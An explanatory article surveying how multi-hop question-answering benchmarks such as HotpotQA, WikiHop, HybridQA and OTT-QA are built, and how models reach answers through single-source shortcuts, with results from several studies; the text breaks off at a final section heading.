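# How question-answering benchmarks are built so that single-source shortcuts fail

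## What is a shortcut, and when does a question need several sources?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers. Researchers count how many questions a language model gets right and use the score to compare models or to follow progress from year to year. Many benchmarks supply text to read with each question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), one of the best known, contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, written by paid crowd workers (people who do small tasks online). The answer to every question is a stretch of words in its paragraph.

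A source is one body of evidence supplied with a question, such as a passage, a table or an image. Each SQuAD question has one source, but other benchmarks supply several, and their builders want questions that nobody can answer from one source alone. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), for instance, contains 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles that are meant to require more than one document. Often they don't, because a model may find the answer in a single document, guess it from the wording, or remember it from training. It then gets the same score as if it had combined the documents.

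A hop is one reasoning step that finds a fact needed for the answer, and a multi-hop question needs at least two. The bridge entity is the person, place or thing that one hop finds and the next hop starts from. If a question asks for the former name of the animal that lives in a certain reserve, the animal is the bridge entity. Gold evidence is the passages, table cells or images that the benchmark's builders marked as needed. Builders also add distractors, which are passages that do not lead to the right answer, so that the model has to search.

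Most of the results are exact match (EM) or F1 scores. EM is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues computed both for SQuAD, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For F1, they treated each answer as a bag of words, ignoring word order. Precision (p) is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall (r) is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. F1 is 2pr / (p + r).

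Suppose the model answers "Barack Obama" and the reference is "President Barack Obama". Both of the model's words are in the reference, so p = 1. The model produced two of the reference's three words, so r = 2/3. F1 is then (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. On SQuAD's test set, one person's answers scored only 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 against other people's, mostly because people disagreed about how many words to include.

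### The Cold War question

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. The question is which country gained independence when the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another reports that India became independent in 1947. The rest are distractors, including one about a war that began in 1950.

The intended route has two hops. The reader finds the date 1947 in the passage on the Cold War, then uses it to pick the country that became independent that year. The date serves as a bridge entity.

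A model can answer this question without finding out when the Cold War began. Only one passage mentions a country gaining independence, so the model can search for any such passage and answer "India". If the benchmark also requires the model to name its evidence, the model can find a passage about the Cold War in a separate search and submit both. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and they built a formal test for it.

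A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer that skips evidence or reasoning the builders intended the question to require. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stresses that answers from partial evidence may be unreliable. For example, adding a passage about Ghana, which became independent in 1957, leaves a model that takes the shortcut with two possible countries and no basis for choosing between them.

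### What it means to need a source

With the Ghana passage added, a reader now needs the date of the Cold War to answer the question, although its wording stays the same. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) argue that whether a question is multi-hop depends on the question and the evidence together. A question with two parts may still take only one hop. The correct answer can also depend on the passages. India is the only right answer here because no passage mentions that Pakistan also became independent in 1947.

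A question needs a source if removing that source leaves no sufficient path to the answer. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to individual steps, where C is the whole context and W is the evidence for one step. The step has conceptual necessity if C without W contains no sufficient path to the answer. It has behavioral necessity for a particular model if the model answers correctly when given C but fails when given C without W.

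Whether a question needs several sources depends on what "sufficient" means. Without the Cold War passage, the rest of the original set no longer proves that India is the answer. It still supports a good guess, because India is the only country mentioned and a test-taker can assume the answer is in the text. Tao and colleagues would count this as a way for a model to bypass a step, alongside recall and evidence that the builders failed to mark. Min and colleagues are stricter and treat a question as single-hop if a reader can answer it by spotting the only paragraph that fits. Their definition seems better for measurement, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model proved it or reached it by elimination.

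A model can use fewer sources than a question needs, or more. When Ghana is among the passages, the question needs the Cold War passage, but a model that learned the date in training will answer correctly without it. With the original passages, which don't include Ghana, a model can reach India by elimination even if the Cold War passage is removed. A cautious model that declines to answer without that passage depends on a source the question does not need.

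### Kinds of shortcut

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) sorts the known shortcuts into four types: entity type, text overlap, statistical bias and position bias. It warns that there may be many more. For questions with several sources, a slightly different list is more useful.

- Only one candidate fits the type of answer. Min and colleagues quote a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal (the bonobo, formerly the pygmy chimpanzee).
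- A clue is so specific that the rest of the question is spare. Another HotpotQA question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an American industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had a single founder, so its name is enough.
- The same fact stands in two sources. If the passage on India said that independence came in the year the Cold War began, nobody would need the passage on the Cold War.
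- The answer options give the answer away. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, show a multiple-choice item in which soda is the only beverage, and a model can pick it as the odd one out without seeing the question.
- A test question has a near-copy in the training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in a test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the matching training set.
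- The model recalls the answer from training. A model that has read enough history can supply both 1947 and India with no passages at all.

Answering correctly from the options alone is not always a problem. In the soda item, the other options are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, so a model might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the soda can. Balepur and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because the model has reconstructed the question and answered it. Their tool therefore has language models answer from the options and then guess the question, and it flags an item only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations. Blind guessing would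 score 25%, but the 87% figure does not separate the use of superficial cues from sensible inference.

Overlap with the training data can account for a large part of a score. Lewis and colleagues had annotators check 1,000 test questions from each of three popular benchmarks, and between 27.5% and 33.6% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, had a paraphrase in the training set. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, a large language model working without documents got 77.2% exact match on the repeated questions and 9.4% on questions whose answers never occurred in training. A program that only looked up the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 22.2% on the whole test. Some of the gap between repeated and new questions may have another cause. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in both sets, so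 the questions without overlap have rarer and perhaps harder answers.

This kind of checking is much harder for today's models because their training data is a large part of the web. Balepur and colleagues use web search as a stand-in for searching the training data and find 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online. But a model can recall an answer without having seen the test item. Researchers measure recall by giving a model the question and no evidence, a setup called question-only or closed-book. In *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on a system that looks up documents step by step, GPT-4o-mini answered 29.4% of a HotpotQA sample exactly right closed-book. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark with questions of two to four hops, it scored 13.1% and GPT-5 scored 25.0%. GPT-5 also often supplied bridge entities that the lookup system had never retrieved.

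Recall therefore differs from the others on the list. A model that remembers 1947 and then remembers which country became independent in 1947 has completed both hops without reading the documents. This makes the score misleading if the benchmark is meant to test how well a model uses documents it has never seen, but not necessarily if it has another purpose.

Shortcuts also do harm in training, at least in small models. Lai and colleagues made two versions of each of a set of SQuAD questions, both reworded so that matching words with the passage would not help. For the easy, or shortcut, version, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned other candidates of the right type, so that the passage for a "who" question named only one person. BiDAF, a reading model that predates large language models, scored 69 F1 on the hard versions when trained without shortcut questions, and 55 when they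 made up 90% of its training questions. Some of the hard versions could still be answered without recognising the paraphrase. In a hand-checked sample, only 30 of the 36 answerable ones required it.

### Where the worry came from

By 2018 researchers had found that models could do well on questions about images while largely ignoring the image, and could often judge whether one sentence follows from another after reading only one of the two. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) applied the same check to five reading comprehension benchmarks, each of which pairs questions with passages. Partial-input models, which are deliberately given only part of the input, are still the standard way to look for shortcuts, though the models tested in that paper are long obsolete and their scores can't be used to judge current ones.

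Kaushik and Lipton trained models on data with either the question or the passage corrupted. For a passage-only model, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. For a question-only model, they kept the question and scrambled the passage. If the model had to select its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words so that it still had answers to choose from. The architecture stayed the same, so if a model trained on corrupted data scores close to one trained on the full data, the original model gained little from the input they corrupted.

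| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, named entities | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

The Children's Book Test asks for the word missing from a sentence, given the twenty sentences before it and ten candidates, so guessing would score 10%. A model given only the question got half of the named entities right. Who-did-What has 3.5 candidates per question on average, and a model given only the passage scored within 15 points of one given both passage and question. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models memorised facts about particular people. The builders of the CNN set had replaced all names with neutral labels to prevent this. On that set, models given only the question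 or only the passage fall much further below the full model, although one of these scores, 38.3%, is still well above chance with about 26 names in a passage.

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of twenty kinds of small puzzle generated from templates. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of them, and on task 18 a question-only model scored 91%, close to the full model's 93%. These comparisons are less informative when the full model does poorly. On task 3, the passage-only model scored 60% and the full model 39%, probably more because the full model had learned the task badly than because of the task itself.

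SQuAD did best in Kaushik and Lipton's test, and they praised its design. But the test only shows that a model needs the passage and some of the question. The survey of shortcuts describes later work in which models answered many reading-comprehension questions using only the passage and the first few words of the question. It also describes an earlier experiment in which models that did well on SQuAD failed when a distracting sentence was added to the passage. Removing the whole passage or the whole question doesn't reveal either weakness.

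Kaushik and Lipton asked builders of new benchmarks to report question-only and passage-only scores and to check how much of the passage matters. They guessed that few had done this because a paper introducing a dataset may have a better chance at a conference if it leaves out an unflattering baseline.

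## How did single-hop models answer questions written to need two documents?

Yang and colleagues took several precautions to make sure that HotpotQA's questions needed two documents. In 2019, a year after the dataset's release, three other groups showed that the questions could often be answered from just one.

### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang and colleagues first tried giving workers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, but most sets had too little in common for a sensible question. They then used Wikipedia's links to pair paragraphs. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the linked article can often serve as a bridge entity. For example, a worker who sees the paragraphs on the band Radiohead and on Thom Yorke can ask when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. Some subjects, such as countries, make poor bridges because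 articles that have little to do with them often link to them, so they took bridge entities only from hand-picked categories of pages.

For about a quarter of the questions, workers instead compared two entries from the same list, such as two basketball players. Yang and colleagues anticipated that some of these questions could be answered from one paragraph. For example, the paragraph on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" They therefore had workers write some yes/no questions as well, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

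Workers earned bonuses for writing many questions, and some wrote questions that could be answered from one paragraph. To find these, Yang and colleagues read three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the collection. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into an easy part of the training set. They moved 18,089 questions this way, about 16% of the total.

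Yang and colleagues next filtered the questions with a model whose design also did well on SQuAD. They trained it on two thirds of the remaining questions and tested it on the other third, rotating the thirds until they had tested it on every question. The model answered 60% correctly and with high confidence, and those questions went into the training set too. The development and test sets, which researchers use to compare models, come entirely from the hard questions that were left.

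But a question can be hard without needing two documents. In samples they checked by hand, Yang and colleagues judged 93.3% of the questions that the model had answered to be multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of those in the development set. By their judgement, the filter did not raise the share of multi-hop questions.

In the main version of the test, each question comes with its two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query. They used tf-idf, which ranks paragraphs by the words and word pairs they share with the query and gives more weight to rare ones. The workers never saw these distractors, so they could not check that a reader would still need both gold paragraphs. In a harder version, called full wiki, the model gets no paragraphs and has to search the openings of all Wikipedia articles.

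Distractor paragraphs chosen by word overlap resemble the question but may not contain another plausible answer. For example, the bonobo question gives a nature reserve's name in French, and its eight distractors are about reserves, islands and a French commune.

Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and judged that only 6% could be answered from one of the two gold paragraphs.

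### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues tested this with single-paragraph BERT, a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It is based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each of the ten paragraphs, the model reads the question and that paragraph, proposes an answer, and scores how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It then submits the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

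The single-hop model scored 67.08 F1 on the development set, compared with 58.28 for Yang and colleagues' model. In March 2019, the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.76 on the test set. A score in the high sixties was therefore not evidence that a system combined documents.

A model can reach an answer by elimination, just by choosing the most promising of ten paragraphs, and it often needs little of the question to do so. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.13. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name", and the right paragraph contains the phrase "formerly called".

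The score of 67 does not mean that 67% of the questions are single-hop. F1 gives partial credit, and a model that cannot tell two or three fitting candidates apart will sometimes guess right. Guessing matters most for comparison questions, which mostly have two possible answers. Min and colleagues sorted these with a set of rules:

- 45% always need both paragraphs, such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively. The model scored 54.46 F1, close to chance.
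- 36% may need both. If the question is whether two publications are both magazines, a reader who learns that one of them isn't can stop there. The model scored 56.16, also close to chance.
- 17% need only one paragraph, such as which of two writers was from England. The model scored 70.54.

The questions in the last group have the same form as the Iron Maiden question that Yang and colleagues warned against. But a single-paragraph model fails on most comparison questions, and the weakness is mainly in the bridge questions.

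Min and colleagues then tried the bridge questions on graduate students in language processing. One group answered 200 questions with all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group got nine, without the gold paragraph that supplies the bridge entity, and scored 82.06. Some students may have already known some of the answers, and Min and colleagues did not test anyone without any paragraphs. Still, the students had not been trained on the collection, and those missing the gold paragraph scored only about five points lower. This answers one possible objection to the BERT experiment, that a model trained on some 90,000 questions may have picked up quirks of the collection that no ordinary reader would notice.

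To find out why one paragraph was enough, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

| Can a reader answer from one paragraph? | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? (The distractors describe other universities.) | 27 |
| Yes, because the distractors are weak | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (No other actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) | 35 |
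| Yes, because part of the question is enough | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
| Yes, because the question has only one hop | When did the band Poison release a certain album? | 8 |

Better distractors could repair the 35 questions in the second row, but not the 34 in the last two rows, which a reader can answer from one paragraph whatever other paragraphs come with it. Even that figure is far above Yang and colleagues' 6%. Their sample included comparison questions, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The main reason is probably that Yang and colleagues looked at which facts the question requires as worded, while Min and colleagues looked at how little a reader needs to answer it.

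### One sentence at a time, and no text at all

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) restricted their models further. Each model scored every sentence separately against the question and picked the best one, which counted as correct if it contained the answer. They ran a simple model and a stronger one, adapted from BiDAF, on the benchmarks HotpotQA, SQuAD and WikiHop.

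| Correct sentence found (%) | SQuAD | HotpotQA | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Simple model | 70.0 | 45.4 | 60.9 |
| Stronger model | 88.0 | 57.2 | 66.1 |

As expected, the models did best on SQuAD, whose questions are mostly single-hop, but the stronger one also found the right sentence for more than half of the questions in the two multi-hop benchmarks. One HotpotQA question asks for the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence with the answer also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words.

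Chen and Durrett note that the test on HotpotQA may overstate what a single-hop model can do, since finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than giving the answer when the sentence contains several plausible ones. The percentages are rough estimates of how many questions have a single-hop shortcut.

WikiHop has a different weakness, which comes from how Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel built it in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017). A program took facts from Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, and removed the last part of each to make a question. For example, the fact that the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai is India became "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?". The program kept only questions whose answer did not appear in the article on the subject. From that article it followed links through chains of up to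 three documents, collecting the documents and every possible answer of the right type that it found in them. The model gets all of these documents and picks from a list of, on average, about 20 options.

Welbl and colleagues knew that generating questions with a program would leave patterns in the data, so they looked for them. The most common answer to questions about a country was the United States. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A rule that used only such pairings of documents and answers got 74.6% of the questions right. The researchers removed every question with a pairing that occurred more than 20 times and limited how often any one answer could appear. This cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738 and lowered the rule's score to 36.7%.

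Chen and Durrett gave a model only the WikiHop question and the list of options, and it scored 59.7%. One published system that read the documents had scored 56.0%, and the best they compared with had scored 64.8%. They again suggest that the model used the expected type of answer. In one question about someone's employer, for example, a Mexican university was the only option that could employ anybody. Welbl and colleagues had already tried a simpler method that also ignored the documents, always choosing the option that was most often right in training for that kind of question. It scored 38.8%, about 21 points lower, so the trained model had found patterns that counting missed.

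As a remedy, Welbl and colleagues had published a second version of WikiHop that replaced the answer options with meaningless labels, both in the list and in the documents, and changed the labels from question to question. On this version, the most-frequent-answer rule scored 12.0%, no better than a random choice, while BiDAF, which read the documents, scored 54.5%, up from 42.9% with real names. Chen and Durrett's result holds only for the version with real names.

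Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine wrong options drawn at random from names in the paragraphs. A model that saw no paragraphs got 68.0%, and one that read them all got 70.0%. They admit that random options are easy to rule out, and careful builders would choose better ones. But adding more options didn't help much, and they advise builders to have models pick the answer out of the text, or at least to report how well a model does without the text.

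### Documents that contradict the shortcut

A question with weak distractors should become multi-hop once the distractors are strong. Min and colleagues tried to strengthen them automatically. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs with the highest word overlap and kept as new distractors the eight that single-paragraph BERT scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 when they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen in the same way.

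The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to connect them and must have found other signs of the right paragraph. Adding more distractors doesn't solve the problem either. With 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search plus the gold ones, the model still scored 53.12. In the full-wiki version it did much worse, scoring 38.40 against 48.87 for the best system, but Min and colleagues attributed this mostly to the search. The bonobo question never mentions bonobos, so a search for its words does not find the paragraph with the answer.

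Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote new distractors instead of searching for them. They read 50 bridge questions from the development set and found that 26 of them had a shortcut, in which a few words of the question lead straight to the answer. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to work as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer by looking for that word and ignoring the singer.

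Their program copies the paragraph with the answer and replaces Mumbai with a similar word, Delhi. The two paragraphs now disagree about where Tata Consultancy Services is based, so the program also replaces the company's name in the copy with the title of a random article, Valencia Street Circuit. The copy then describes a different company in Delhi, for which the singer never worked, and Mumbai is the only right answer. A model that looks only for a headquarters finds both cities.

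A made-up company that no other paragraph mentions would be easy to spot, and a model could learn to ignore it. The program therefore also adds the real article with that title. The new documents replace old distractors, so the total stays at ten. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered questions and found none in which a fake document contradicted the true answer. They did not change the comparison questions.

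The table gives exact match scores for four models. The baseline, which Jiang and Bansal class as single-hop, has the same design as the model Yang and colleagues used to pick out the hard questions. Jiang and Bansal built the two-hop model, which focuses on one part of the question at a time and is also trained to find the bridge entity. Each of these two models has a variant that is also trained to mark the supporting sentences.

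| Exact match (%) | Original documents | With fake documents | With fake documents, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model, marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

The baseline lost more than a third of its score, and in 96.3% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the wrong answer came at least partly from a fake document. The two-hop model did better but still lost 13 points, so a two-step design does not by itself ensure that a model uses both steps.

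Training on fake documents recovered about 11 of the 16 points the baseline had lost, and the models that mark their evidence recovered completely. These gains are harder to interpret than those of single-paragraph BERT, because Jiang and Bansal's models receive all the paragraphs. They may have learned to follow the bridge entity or to recognise fake documents. The title precaution removes one way of recognising the fakes, but a paragraph about an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited is odd in other ways.

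Adding fake documents also can't make every question require two documents. One HotpotQA question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The paragraph on *The Babadook* names the producers and describes the film as her debut, so any competing fake would contradict the true answer.

Jiang and Bansal advise writers to keep the last part of a question vague, because a detailed one matches the sentence with the answer too closely. They recommend the question that asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, because "what government position" gives a model little to match. Min and colleagues used the same question as their example of weak distractors. Although it is well written, a reader given the ten paragraphs that came with it could still answer without first identifying the actress.

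### Did the strong models take the shortcuts?

Single-paragraph BERT and the sentence models show that a model can score many points by using shortcuts but, as Trivedi and colleagues object, not how much the leading models rely on them. A system that scores 69 may answer mostly the same questions as single-paragraph BERT in the same way, or it may combine documents and fail for other reasons. Jiang and Bansal's experiment comes closer to settling this, because their models could use both gold paragraphs, and many of their answers changed when a fake paragraph contradicted the shortcut. Even there, a model might have used both paragraphs for the original question and then failed to distinguish between several nearly identical ones.

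Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, tested whether strong models could answer each step of a multi-hop question separately. They used a program to split each of 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions, checked the results by hand, and removed questions that a checker thought did not need multi-hop reasoning. In one example, a model was asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for the film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked to name the film, it said *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

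Tang and colleagues tested three leading models with published code. Depending on the model, 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions it answered correctly had at least one sub-question that it got wrong. These figures use exact match, which counts "1986 to 2013" as wrong if the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". With looser matching, they fall to between 38% and 49%.

Not all of these failures point to a shortcut. A model that jumps straight to the answer should fail the sub-question about the bridge entity and get the final one right, as with *End of Days*. This happened for 30% to 34% of the correctly answered questions by exact match, and for 22% to 25% by the looser standard. In the remaining failures, the model got the final sub-question wrong, although that sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the full question. A shortcut doesn't explain these errors, but the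 models had trained on long questions and may have handled short ones badly. Getting both sub-questions right doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since a model could answer each from a single paragraph and still take the shortcut on the full question.

Both tests give different results on later models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated them on large language models given only a few examples in the prompt and no special training on HotpotQA. Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, got at least one sub-question wrong for about a fifth of the full questions it answered correctly. Tang and colleagues' comparable figures, also based on a loose standard for correct answers, were 38% to 49%. Conversely, for 25% of all the questions, Llama-2-13B answered both sub-questions correctly but the full question wrongly.

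Jiang and Bansal's fake documents had little effect on these models. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them, and the scores of two larger models also changed little. Bhuiya and colleagues warn that this does not prove the models reason soundly. They point out that no other paragraph leads to the company each fake document describes, and that a language model may have subtler ways to skip the first hop than matching words. One of these ways is now memory. In *GRASP* (2026), a paper on multi-hop search, Google's Gemini scored competitively on HotpotQA without any paragraphs. The current models that Tao and colleagues tested still answered 69.7% of questions correctly when a piece of gold evidence was removed, compared with 81.2% when they had all the evidence.

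## How do builders get questions that need both a table and a text?

HotpotQA pairs Wikipedia paragraphs, and the one with the answer often shares enough words with the question to reveal the answer. A table and a text have less in common. For example, Wikipedia has a table of the athletes who carried Burma's flag at each Olympic Games, but a reader has to open an athlete's article to find their sport or date of birth. In *HybridQA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020) used this difference to collect about 70,000 hybrid questions, which are supposed to need both a table and a text.

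Researchers had already built systems that combined a database with text, but they had no test questions that needed both. Instead, they took questions written for the database alone, hid some of its entries at random and supplied text in their place. These questions didn't necessarily need both sources, so a system that combined them might have little advantage over one that didn't.

### Six questions per table

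Chen and colleagues collected 13,000 Wikipedia tables small enough for a worker to take in at a glance, with 5 to 20 rows and 3 to 6 columns. In each table, more than 35% of the cells link to other articles. For each link, they saved up to twelve sentences from the introduction of the linked article. The average table has 16 rows, 70 cells and 44 links.

Each table became one task on the crowd-work website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker saw the table and its passages and wrote six questions with their answers. A task took 12 minutes on average and paid $2.30, or about 38 cents per question.

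The guidelines required every question to combine steps in the table with steps in the text. A table step could be picking out rows by a condition (such as a date after 2010), finding the highest or earliest value in a column, moving from one cell to another in the same row, or reading off a value. A text step could be picking out a passage by a description or taking the answer from a passage. The answer had to be the shortest stretch of words, from either a cell or a passage, that answered the question. The task page showed many worked examples, and five graduate students in computer science decided whether to accept each finished task.

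In the flag-bearer table, one column links to articles on the Games and another to articles on the athletes. A question might ask which city hosted the Games where a judoka carried the flag. The reader searches the athletes' biographies for a judoka, finds his row in the table, follows it to the Games, and opens the passage on those Games to find the city. This route from passage to table to passage is the most common in the collection. The table below gives the share of each route, with made-up questions about the flag bearers.

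| Route to the answer | Share of questions | How such a question might look |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, table, passage | 35.1% | Which city hosted the Games where the judoka carried the flag? |
| Table, passage | 23.4% | When was the flag bearer at the 2012 Games born? |
| Passage, table | 20.3% | In which year did the judoka carry the flag? |
| Table and passage together pick out a cell | 17.3% | Which flag bearer of the 1990s was a boxer? |
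| Two routes, then a comparison | 3.1% | Who was born first, the flag bearer of 2012 or of 2016? |
| Several routes, then a highest or lowest value | 0.8% | In which year did the oldest flag bearer take part? |

### Spotting a fake hybrid question

Chen and colleagues knew the work of Kaushik and Lipton and of Chen and Durrett, and ran a preliminary study of their own workers' habits. Many workers asked about the top rows of the table, so the researchers highlighted regions spread evenly over the tables and encouraged workers to ask about those. Workers also tended to ask about the first few sentences of a passage, so a program located each answer in the passages and rejected a task if all six of its answers came from the opening sentences.

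Both measures make it harder to guess an answer from its position, but neither makes a question need two sources. The third control was meant to do that, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the most difficult. Their example asks when the Burmese "runner flag bearer" of the 2012 Olympics was born. The intended route is to find the name Zaw Win Thet in the table's row for 2012, then look up the date of birth in his biography. But no other flag bearer in the table was a runner, so a reader can search the biographies for a runner and find the date without opening the table. The graduate students had to identify and reject such questions.

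The word "runner" would be harmless in a question asking which year the runner carried the flag, because the reader would need the biographies to find out who was a runner and the table to find the year. Here the reader can skip the table, because the biography contains both the description and the answer. A reviewer therefore has to check both where the answer comes from and whether the description fits anyone else in the table. A second runner among the flag bearers would make the question require both sources, just as a second actress with a government post would have repaired a HotpotQA question.

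This is a lot of work for five people. If they shared the 13,000 tasks evenly, each judged 2,600 tasks containing a total of 15,600 questions, and more if workers had to redo the rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues then filtered the 78,000 questions automatically. They dropped a question if its answer was longer than 20 words or if the program could not find the answer in the table or the passages. They also dropped it if a tf-idf search, which matches words, led straight from the question to the passage with the answer, because nobody would need the table to find that passage. The filters left 69,611 questions.

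Word matching is a weak test, though. It can catch the fake question about the runner if the biography uses the word "runner", but probably not if it says "sprinter" or only lists races. A trained model like the single-paragraph BERT of Min and colleagues could connect these to "runner". The filter also looks only for questions that a passage can answer without the table, not for questions that the table can answer without a passage. Chen and colleagues later trained a table-only and a text-only model, and each got fewer than 20% of the questions exactly right, but they did not use these models to remove questions.

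Both the filter and the rule about opening sentences also depend on finding the right passage. HybridQA's workers didn't mark where their answers came from, so a program had to look for matching words. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question Answering*, found that in about 40% of the training questions the answer occurs in more than one row of the table or its linked passages, and in some cases in 19 rows. If the answer is "2018", many passages may contain it for unrelated reasons. In a hand check of a later collection based on HybridQA, about 15% of such automatic matches were wrong. Some questions that a single passage can answer may therefore have stayed in the dataset because the program compared them with the wrong passage.

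### Questions that stand without their table

HybridQA gives the model the right table and its passages. OTT-QA, introduced in *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2020) by a second team under HybridQA's first author, is designed to make the model search for both. It comes with over 400,000 tables and 5 million passages from Wikipedia, and the test questions don't include the links between them.

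Most HybridQA questions make no sense without their table. For example, a question might mention "the players" because its table lists Dutch players. Chen and colleagues first removed questions longer than 30 words and tables with too little accompanying information, which left 46,000 questions. Workers then used the page title and the section's heading and text to edit each question until it had a single answer. They could only insert a few words or replace pronouns, which often produced clumsy sentences, so the researchers sent the worst quarter back to be made shorter and more natural.

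OTT-QA also adds 2,200 new questions about 1,100 new tables, mainly in its development and test sets, to guard against models exploiting patterns in the 13,000 tables that all the earlier questions were about. Workers wrote the new questions by HybridQA's method.

A rewritten question had to keep its meaning and its answer, read fluently, and still need both the table and the passages. To enforce this, the researchers checked one question from each batch of six by the same worker and accepted or rejected the whole batch accordingly. They accepted 71% of the batches and reassigned the rest until the work passed. The 29% failure rate suggests that about 29% of all the submitted questions had some fault, if only an awkward phrase. If faults were equally likely in every batch, the five unchecked questions in an accepted batch would be faulty at the same rate. The check therefore improves the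 collection only to the extent that faults are concentrated among careless workers.

Rewriting makes some shortcuts harder and others easier. Elimination becomes much harder because a model has 5 million passages to search and can no longer pick the only runner out of a few biographies. But the rewritten question includes more details, which may also appear in the passage with the answer. For example, a question about the flag bearer "at the 2012 Summer Olympics" is easy to match with a biography that mentions carrying the flag at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The more of Wikipedia a model can search, the more likely it also is to find the table's facts repeated in prose.

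Chen and colleagues sorted 100 OTT-QA questions by hand and judged that 13 needed only one table or one passage, 57 needed one of each, and 30 needed two passages and a table. They also noted that some questions could be answered another way because Wikipedia repeats information. One passage was enough for 9 questions, two passages without a table for 18, and two tables without a passage for 4. If they counted no question twice, at least 31 of the 100 can be answered without a table or without a text, although every question was supposed to need both.

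### An audit of 100 questions per benchmark

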